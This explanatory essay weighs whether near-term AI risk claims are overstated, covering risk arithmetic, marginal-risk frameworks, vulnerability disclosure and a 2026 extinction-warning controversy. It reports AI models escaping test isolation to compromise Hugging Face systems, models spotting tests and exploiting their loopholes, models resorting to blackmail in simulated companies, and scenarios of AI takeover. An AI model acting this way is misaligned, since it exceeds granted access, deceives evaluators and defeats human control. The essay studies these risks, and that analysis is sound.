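# Are near-term AI risk claims overstated, and is disclosure a better response than alarm or restriction?

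## What counts as an overstated risk claim, and three ways to respond

Since about 2019, AI companies, researchers and campaigners have warned that AI systems will soon cause serious harm, including mass propaganda, engineered pathogens, automated hacking, widespread job loss and human extinction. Critics reply that many of these warnings are exaggerated. Some add that people with evidence of a danger should publish it, along with their methods, because this would serve the public better than alarm or restriction. The disagreement is partly about whether the harms came, when, and how large they were, and partly about what to do with evidence that is incomplete or itself dangerous.

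The argument reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when a group of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and said that reducing the risk should be "a global priority". The statement gave no date, mechanism or evidence. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that hosts the statement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that a preamble explained that people found the most severe risks hard to talk about and that a short text might open up discussion. On the same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really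 an Urgent Priority?* that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. Sceptics gained ground in 2024, according to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*. Two of the best known, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, regard AI as a "normal" technology akin to electricity, as the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarised their position. By May 2026 the dispute had turned to who may see the evidence. Anthropic had used a model named Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws, and its partners had worked under confidentiality agreements. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reported that the company was loosening those agreements.

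### A risk claim is a chain

A near-term risk claim is a statement that AI systems in use now, or likely to arrive within about five years, will cause a named harm. Four smaller claims make it up: a model has some capability, someone who would misuse it can get access, that person uses it for the purpose, and harm follows. (For job losses no villain is needed. An employer buys the product and cuts staff.)

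Most of the evidence that companies publish concerns the capability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that company safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, and that capabilities are only the source of a risk. They quote a formula from earlier work by Wisakanto and colleagues:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

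To illustrate the multiplication, suppose a company announces that its new model will let amateurs cut off a town's water within a year. In the company's laboratory, the model wrote working attack code for a replica pump controller in nine runs out of ten. The test was sound, so the capability factor is 0.9. For one would-be attacker, the chance of getting the model with its safeguards disabled is 0.3, and the chance of making a serious attempt that year, given access, is 0.1. The chance that an attempt beats the real utility's defences and that the staff then fail to run the pumps by hand is 0.05.

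0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00135

That is about 1 in 740. If the country has ten such people, the expected number of successful attacks in the year is 0.0135, and the announcement is almost certainly false even though the test result behind it is true. If it has a thousand, the expected number is 1.35 and the announcement looks about right. The test result doesn't show how many such people there are, which is why Murray and colleagues estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the damage per success separately from the chance that an attempt works.

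Multiplying probabilities can also understate a risk. The factors depend on one another, since more people will try an attack if a model makes it easy. A critic can also make any risk look small by adding steps, since ten steps at 0.8 each multiply to about 0.11. Murray and colleagues warn that splitting a risk very finely forces the modeller to pick specific pathways and miss others that an expert's overall judgement would have covered. To test whether a reviewer would catch bad numbers, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who disputed all three. That is encouraging, but it was one reviewer, in a field with a long record of real attacks to compare against.

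### Five ways to overstate a claim, and to understate it

People can exaggerate how large a harm is, how new it is, how soon it will happen, how much of the work the AI did, or how much a test result implies about the world. They can also play down a risk in the same five ways.

The size of a risk is often the hardest part of a claim to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, finds that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. There is therefore too little data to support calling these harms either an epidemic or marginal.

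A warning overstates novelty when it credits AI with something people could already do. For example, a chatbot that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens is less alarming when the same information is already on the open internet. *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism*, a reply to the extinction statement by David Moschella of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, makes the opposite mistake of understating what is new. Moschella grants that deepfakes are a serious problem but expects viewers to grow sceptical, as they did with Photoshop. But Photoshop never let an unskilled teenager produce a convincing sexual image of a classmate in minutes, as deepfake tools do.

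Both sides of the same exchange handled timing badly. Moschella argued that the statement created a false sense of urgency by comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which strike suddenly, whereas AI risks build up over time as climate change does. Lazar and colleagues made the point more sharply. They argued that signatories who really expected existing systems or their immediate successors to kill everyone should have been shutting down their data centres, and that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was some way off. These are good objections to a warning without a date. But Moschella then asserted that machine intelligence surpassing that of humans "won't happen for a very long time, if ever", and offered no more evidence for that than the signatories had offered for extinction. The ITIF essay also made a forecast when it treated most of the twelve common fears it listed,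 from job loss to rogue machines, as manageable over time.

The AI's share of the work matters because headlines tend to give the machine all of it, or none. Between November 2025 and November 2026, according to the vulnerability dashboard of Anthropic (2026), the company's Claude models produced 37,966 candidate software flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. Anyone who says that AI found 38,000 vulnerabilities leaves out the human checking, which is the slow part of the process, and counts tens of thousands of unreviewed candidates. Anyone who says that people did the real work has to explain the 94.2%. (Reviewers gave priority to the more serious findings, so the rate may not hold for the rest.)

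Risk claims can also go wrong when they infer real-world risk from test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. People usually cite this gap to question alarming results, often rightly, because a laboratory removes most of what makes a crime difficult. But a reassuring score may also hide a dangerous capability, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

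Commercial motives can lead companies to overstate or understate risk. AI companies may have reasons to exaggerate their products' power, but the best documented corporate deceptions about risk are understatements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes two industries in which companies called for more evidence of risks that their own research had already shown. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in internal research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called climate projections speculative.

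### Marginal risk

The water example left out a comparison. Would-be attackers had tools before the model existed, and what matters for a decision about the model is its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around this idea for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It has six steps, and their own treatment of fake sexual images of real people shows how they work:

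1. Identify the threat and the people behind it. Here they are mostly individuals or online groups, who target acquaintances and public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and users of one Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 such images with older techniques.
3. Describe existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates takedowns across them.
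4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can tune an open model to depict a specific person, non-experts can then use the result, and real cases have followed.
5. Ask how easily society can defend itself against the addition. The models run on a phone or a laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible, though a crackdown on specially tailored versions is.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already out.

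Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable. Using the same six steps, they judged the marginal risk from automated searching of software for flaws to be low, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They made this second judgment in February 2024, assuming that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. That assumption needs fresh testing now that models find tens of thousands of candidate flaws.

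Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be correct, but does not by itself demonstrate added risk. The framework also cannot be used on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with what was available before.

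It is hard to choose a baseline for measuring the risk a model adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers compare against human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. If each release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small increase while the total nearly doubles in seven releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already on the market, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company may reason that it can weaken its safeguards if a rival has done so. But as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes, some harms, such as bad health advice,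 grow with a company's number of users whatever its rival does. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the concept of marginal risk has come to justify unacceptable risk-taking. That seems too strong as an argument against measuring added risk, but it is a fair criticism of developers who report nothing else.

Even when people agree on what to compare a model with, they can accurately describe the added risk in two ways. If older tools gave the would-be attacker in the water example a 0.0009 chance of success, the new model raises that chance by 50% in relative terms, or by 0.00045 in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the absolute figure, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

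### Alarm, restriction and disclosure

Someone who accepts a risk claim can respond in three ways. Alarm is a public warning meant to raise concern, with or without published evidence. Restriction limits who may build, release or use a model, by company choice or by law. Disclosure makes the methods and evidence behind a claim available, either to everyone or to selected reviewers.

The 2023 statement was only alarm, but the three responses are often combined. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. The safeguards were a restriction, and telling the public the reason for them was a disclosure and, to some extent, an alarm. So disclosure can supply grounds for alarm or restriction, but often cannot replace them. Those grounds matter to governments facing what the *International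 AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on poor evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

Bommasani and colleagues reduce the design of any disclosure rule to what information comes out and who receives it. The answers vary a good deal:

- Full publication puts methods, data and results in front of everyone. Any competent critic can repeat the work, and so can any competent attacker.
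- Controlled disclosure shows sensitive evidence only to vetted outsiders, such as a government institute or an auditor. The public has to trust their judgement.
- Independent evaluation has a body that did not build the model test it. How much this is worth depends on the time and access the testers get, who pays them, and whether they may publish what they find.
- A confidential report to government lets officials act, but leaves everyone else unable to check the danger or the official response.
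- A bare statement gives the conclusion alone.

Unlike the rest, independent evaluation produces evidence that the developer may lack. Bommasani and colleagues consider it essential because they think developers cannot fully understand the risks of their own technology, but they also report that companies' terms of service often prohibit it. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such research.

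Developers also disclose least about what happens once people use their models, which is the information most needed to assess risk claims. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on the information they make public, the average was 15% for this category, compared with 31% for safeguards and 47% for risks. The category holds most of the evidence about use and harm, and without it outsiders are left arguing over capability tests.

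### Telling the maker first

Security researchers have worked for decades on how to publish dangerous information, and their usual answer is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use, tells the maker privately. The maker prepares a fix, and then the public learns of both. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a long-established centre for handling such reports, explains that a public warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a fix exists. Before publication, someone must also confirm that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is, and afterwards users must install the fix. If the maker does not respond, or many companies share the flaw, a neutral coordinator can step in.

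CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says people still disagree strongly about when to disclose a vulnerability, how much detail to give and whom to tell. It avoids the older name "responsible disclosure" because makers call it irresponsible to publish before a fix, while finders call it irresponsible to fix slowly. The usual compromise is a deadline, typically 90 days, after which the finder publishes. This gives the maker time to fix the problem and a reason to do so.

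AI is straining that compromise. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's 90-day deadline on 1 January 2027 to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with a target of seven days when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, so that users can install it. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers can find the same flaws with similar models. Yet by 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629, about one in eight. Many of those maintainers are volunteers, and a shorter deadline does not increase the time they can spend on fixes.

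Before it publishes the full report on a finding, the company also publishes a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) links to the report, anyone can run the formula again and confirm that the text has not changed since the hash was published. Until then, readers cannot tell whether the flaw is real, only that the company has committed to a description that others will be able to check.

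Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes a similar process for AI models, in which developers would tell one another about serious risks and the countermeasures they have found. This could work well for a trick that defeats a chatbot's safeguards, because each developer can change its own model before the trick becomes public. It would work much less well for a pathogen recipe. There is no manufacturer to notify, a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch, and some of the evidence may never be safe to publish.

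## The warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. In seven posts he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt.

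The same night, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

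Hubinger's ten-year period ends in about 2036, six years after Coxon's date, but people soon confused the two. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, summarised Hubinger's figure as a forecast for "this decade" above a post that quoted it correctly. In a follow-up quoted by NDTV, Hubinger also wrote that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.

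Five days later, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, by paddo's count. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. He thought the timing explained much of the difference, because the public had turned against data centres that spring. He also pointed to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the post's audience is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

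The warning drew responses from prominent AI researchers, officials and politicians. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the affair as a "doom loop". According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the presidential adviser David Sacks wanted Anthropic to pause its planned share offering until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called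 for the industry to pace its work, though not to stop it. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

### What Coxon could testify to

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon could testify to how people at those companies think because he had spent three years inside them. But Coxon's job, Marcus wrote, gave him no special knowledge of how a machine might wipe out a species.

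There is fairly good evidence about what people in the field believe. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The belief is not limited to one company. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The typical machine-learning researcher in that survey gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

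It is less clear how widely people inside the companies share this fear. Coxon wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which seems inconsistent with his sentence about "the people building AI" in general. Colleagues who agreed with him also had more reason to post than those who were unconcerned. An easy way to settle the matter would be to poll technical staff at both companies anonymously about a specific event by a specific date.

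Coxon offered much less evidence for his charge that neither company was acting responsibly. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he produced no emails, no screenshots and no example of a manager ignoring a warning. Ian Krietzberg, a journalist she quoted, said Coxon was not blowing the whistle, since he revealed nothing about the companies that was not already public. Coxon more or less conceded this, saying he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors but feared what the pressure to race would do later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

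In Coxon's defence, he was objecting to something the companies do openly, so a leaked email might have added little. Hubinger arguably made the most useful disclosure of the week. He is in charge of alignment science at a leading developer, and he said publicly that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence. He is well placed to say so because it concerns his own work, and others can hold the company to his statement.

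Coxon's only argument in the thread that AI could kill everyone by 2030 was the pace of progress. He wrote that superhuman systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire "real power and resources", and that progress was not slowing. He also wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous. Gizmodo's *The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All* suggested two comparable dangers, a current war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal and continued greenhouse gas emissions.

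Benthall (2026) objected in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that the threat was undefined. He used a standard formula for risk, which multiplies the hazard, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed. The exposure is enormous because it includes everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later, but the hazard is just "AI", a word that covers everything from spam filters to systems nobody has built. Putting a date on the event makes the claim even harder to support. Davila Montenegro (2026) pointed out in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting that anyone will deploy them by then, that they will defeat the safeguards, or that they will eliminate humanity. Each of those steps needs its own argument. Davila Montenegro also noticed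 that Coxon had written "could", a word people tend to drop when they repeat a warning as a deadline.

### The missing path

Marcus's main objection is to the last of those steps. Even if machines became superintelligent, wanted to take over, and nobody could unplug them, it would not follow that they could kill every human being. Marcus says he has never seen anyone in the worried camp give a sophisticated explanation of how they would. He takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously as risks, but he knows of no realistic scenario for extinction.

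People have tried to explain how AI could kill everyone. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and so cannot make them care about good things. He argued that if developers keep growing smarter systems this way, very capable machines will rearrange the world to suit aims that nobody chose. This argument is mainly about motive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, described a physical route to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez. In his scenario, companies convert car factories to make robots, as governments converted factories in wartime. Superintelligent systems in data centres direct the robots' work, or at first coach unskilled people through it by phone. Competition between countries pushes everyone to go along. Once machines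 can build and maintain their own supply chain, they no longer need human workers, and Kokotajlo expects them to take over by default.

People who worry about extinction can also reply that they don't need to know in detail how AI would kill everyone. Someone who sues a company with a hundred good lawyers can expect to lose without knowing which argument will beat him. That is a reasonable argument for expecting humans to lose a contest with more capable AI, but they could lose without going extinct. Machines might control the economy and leave people alive, for instance because killing the last few million in remote places would take effort and gain them nothing.

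So Marcus's objection seriously weakens the claim that AI will kill everyone, especially by 2030, because converting the world's factories would take time even with excellent instructions. It does less to weaken the claim that people could permanently lose control of very capable systems, with terrible results. Christiano's warning was closer to this second claim. He wrote that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people "could die" if that happens.

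### Will AI spread slowly?

Some sceptics accept that AI may become extremely capable but deny that it will change the world suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and institutions change how they work. They argue that adoption sets the pace. Factory owners needed decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In hospitals, power grids and other places where mistakes can kill, rules and caution slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, because an AI system can do only what people give it access to do, and they can withhold access from systems that have not proved reliable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right,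 society will see problems while they are small and have time to correct them.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that *AI as Normal Technology* stays popular because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave a better answer in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), arguing that AI spreads faster than electric motors did because individual workers start using it without waiting for their institutions.

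The accident that Hubinger fears would begin inside a laboratory, where a developer uses AI to build stronger AI, so it could happen however quickly or slowly hospitals and power companies adopt the technology. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had decided to give them that access.

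People disagree about what such an incident shows. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, which better security practice can reduce, though he granted that alignment looks much harder than security. But Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, said that ten thousand agents working together would eventually find a way in. Hall noted that defenders developed their methods against human attackers, who need to sleep, unlike AI agents.

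Physical limits also slow self-improving software, which still needs chips, electricity and cooling. Davila Montenegro, a physicist by training, cites the International Energy Agency's 2025 projection that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 415 in 2024. Growth on that scale requires construction. But he cautions that these limits guarantee nothing, because better algorithms can do more with existing hardware, and an attacker can use other people's hardware.

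In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds a system that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it were deployed soon, and that alignment is unsolved. They disagree mainly about how close that system is, and a theory of how factories adopted electric motors cannot settle that question.

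### Where the percentages come from

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters of extinction from AI have neither a record of past cases nor a tested theory to work from. Insurers have such a record for house fires, and astronomers have such a theory for asteroid strikes. Forecasts of extinction from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on ordinary political and economic questions, gave 0.38%.

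The published numbers also describe different events, so they should not be read as a consensus. Hubinger's 10% is for the death of all humans within ten years. The 5% in the AI Impacts survey also includes outcomes of similar severity, and Benthall reasonably asked what outcomes could be similar to human extinction. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", though Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) placed it alongside estimates from Hinton and Elon Musk.

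Hubinger's estimate is "more than 10% within a decade", so the risk by 2030 should be lower. If, for illustration, a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, the chance of getting through any one year would be the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895. The annual risk would then be just over 1%, and the risk over the four years to 2030 about 4%. He presumably puts less than 4% before 2030 and more in the later years, because his concern is with systems that do not yet exist. A headline that changes his claim to "dead by 2030" therefore more than doubles his minimum estimate for that date.

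The numbers are still useful. A government that declines to estimate a risk must still decide how much to spend on it, and that decision implies an estimate. Davila Montenegro notes that researchers can study an event with no precedent by examining possible mechanisms and testing the parts. Axios observed that a researcher's 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but that almost nobody would board an aircraft whose own safety chief gave it a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The figures are best read as a sign that people who know the technology are seriously worried. They are too imprecise for a calculation that depends on whether the answer is 1% or 10%.

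### Failed predictions and quiet months

Sceptics often point to the record of past warnings. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Amodei himself, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, grants that during 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices gained prominence and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

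Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a different complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run an AI company, Mechanize, and were answering critics who say that its work will destroy the world. They say that there is no standard argument for doom to respond to and, as their title suggests, that nothing could prove such stories wrong. This conflicts with the complaint that predictions of doom have failed, since a prediction that failed was falsifiable. The fair conclusion is that some people made testable forecasts that turned out wrong, while others have made forecasts that nobody can score, and each person's record should count only against that person.

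People worried about AI risk reply that the trend matters more than the present level of harm. Amodei's record supports this, since he did not exaggerate the risk and was right about its direction. In November 2024 he said that current models were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk to people, but that the technology was changing quickly (Fortune, 2024). Within two years, models from two companies had broken into real systems during tests.

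But growing capability is only one of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. The research group METR measures how long tasks take human experts and estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. That length has grown quickly. Davila Montenegro accepts that this trend is relevant to forecasting but objects that using it to predict a date for catastrophe requires a causal model, which the benchmark does not contain. He raises a similar objection about Anthropic's 2025 tests of 16 models in simulated companies, where some models resorted to blackmail. The testers had deliberately restricted the harmless options, so the results revealed a mechanism but did not show how often it would operate in real use.

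How much, then, should a period without disaster reassure anyone? Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives an answer once the claim is specific enough. Take a warning that a new model will soon cause some visible harm, and a reader who thinks it as likely to be true as false. If the warning is true, there is a 50% chance of seeing the harm within six months. If it is false, there is a 5% chance of seeing something similar anyway. Six months pass and nothing happens. A true warning had a 50% chance of producing that silence and a false one had a 95% chance, so:

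P(true, given no harm) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.25 / 0.725 ≈ 0.34

The reader's belief should fall from 50% to about 34%. That is a real drop, but it is far from a refutation.

Now suppose that the warning led people to take precautions, and that these cut the chance of visible harm under a true warning from 50% to 10%. Silence is then almost as likely whether the warning is true or false:

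P(true, given no harm) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.45 / 0.925 ≈ 0.49

The second reader's belief hardly moves, so the gap between the two readers widens with time. If each half-year is independent and the odds stay the same, two quiet years bring the first reader down to about 7% and leave the second at about 45%. This is why people who warned of a danger and people who doubted them can both feel vindicated by the same two uneventful years.

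But crediting precautions also makes harm weaker evidence that the warning was true. If harm appears after six months, the first reader's belief rises to 91% and the second reader's only to 67%, because precautions that worked would have made harm unlikely even under a true warning. The appeal to precautions is also easy to abuse, since anyone can claim that their warning prevented a disaster. To justify the 49%, the person who issued the warning has to name the precaution and show that it had an effect, for example by publishing how many attempts at misuse a safeguard blocked.

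The calculation is of little use for extinction itself. Hubinger says that present models carry low risk, so he and a sceptic would both expect months without a catastrophe now, and such months don't favour either view. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to record it. Evidence about the earlier steps could distinguish the two views, especially evidence on whether AI is really speeding up AI development and whether alignment methods are keeping up.

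### Money and attention

The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word criti-hype in 2021 for criticism that accepts and spreads inflated claims about a technology's power. For example, a critic who warns that an app controls its users' minds repeats the advertiser's boast about the app's influence. Marcus applies the idea to warnings of extinction. He argues that a decade of these warnings has mainly made the leading companies richer, because investors who hear that a product might end the world conclude that it must be extremely powerful. He also argues that the resulting concentration of power is itself dangerous.

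The timing in September made the charge somewhat more credible. Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications disaster or calculated "fear marketing", as Axios put it. Critics also suspect that large companies want rules that only they can afford to meet. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had already questioned the idea of limiting AI development to a few actors (Fortune, 2025). Amodei called the accusation that he wanted to keep the technology for his own company "the most outrageous lie I’ve ever heard" (Fortune, 2025).

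Coxon doesn't fit this theory well. He resigned after about four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held equity in OpenAI, so he had some financial interest. He also sought attention. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* ran an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his thread appeared. But people with something to say usually want others to hear it, so an arrangement with a newspaper isn't evidence of insincerity.

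The colleagues who backed him were still employed by a company about to sell shares, and their posts could easily have hurt it. Sacks did call for a halt to the sale. In a television clip in Grabien's *In the Immediate Future, There's a Chance We Could All Die*, Coxon insisted that these people were sincere even when "begging to be regulated". The 2022 survey also suggests that such concern is sincere, since most of the researchers who answered it had no share sale to promote.

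Marcus agrees that people at the companies believe what they say. His argument still holds, because a sincere warning can inflate a valuation as well as a cynical one. But it does not show that the warning is false. Investors may be right that the technology is powerful, and that same power may make it dangerous. The companies' financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence that does not depend on their word.

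### False alarms and missed alarms

Many people who doubt the 10% still think the companies should act on it, because being wrong in one direction costs so much more than being wrong in the other. A precaution is worth taking when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, r the share of that probability the precaution removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the precaution, which society pays whether or not the danger was real. Suppose a measure would cut the risk by a quarter. At Hubinger's 10%, it is worth paying up to 2.5% of everything at stake (0.1 × 0.25). At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the limit is about 0.1%. That is a much smaller share, but 0.1% of everything is still a great deal of money. (The comparison flatters the sceptics slightly, if anything, since their figure covers the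 whole period to 2100.)

Testing by independent evaluators is cheap enough to be worthwhile whether the risk of extinction is 10% or 0.38%, provided it reduces that risk at all. A temporary ban on improving AI models, which Coxon suggested might be necessary, would delay medicines and much else, so it might be worthwhile at 10% but not at 0.38%. Doubts about the extinction figures are therefore a strong objection to a ban but a weak one to testing.

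One of two good replies to this reasoning is that it proves too much. If L is large enough, even an invented danger with a one-in-a-million probability can justify almost any expense, and people can invent endless dangers. Supporters of precaution therefore need to show a credible mechanism for the harm before they multiply its probability by L. Davila Montenegro also requires a credible mechanism, and holds that credible mechanisms of severe harm can justify precautions before anyone has a precise probability.

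The other reply is that C is larger than it looks. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, said that Coxon's generalities would raise public fear and lead to "terrible policy", as Forlini reported. A false alarm also makes people less willing to listen to the next warning. Amodei thinks something like this has already happened. He blames the sensational warnings of 2023 and 2024 for a predictable backlash, after which enthusiasm for AI's opportunities drove many political decisions. If he is right, exaggerating the danger made it harder to deal with, so even someone convinced of the danger has a reason to prefer modest claims backed by evidence to dramatic, unsupported ones.

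### Publishing a forecast

Forlini wanted "receipts" from Coxon. No document can prove what a machine will do in 2030, so the demand is more natural for claims about past events. But forecasters can publish their reasoning, and the AI Futures Project has done so more thoroughly than most.

The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. The columnist Ross Douthat introduced it to *New York Times* readers as a forecast that some kind of "machine god" might be here by 2027, bringing either utopia or the threat of death. The scenario drew on a quantitative model, and the group put the model's assumptions and code online.

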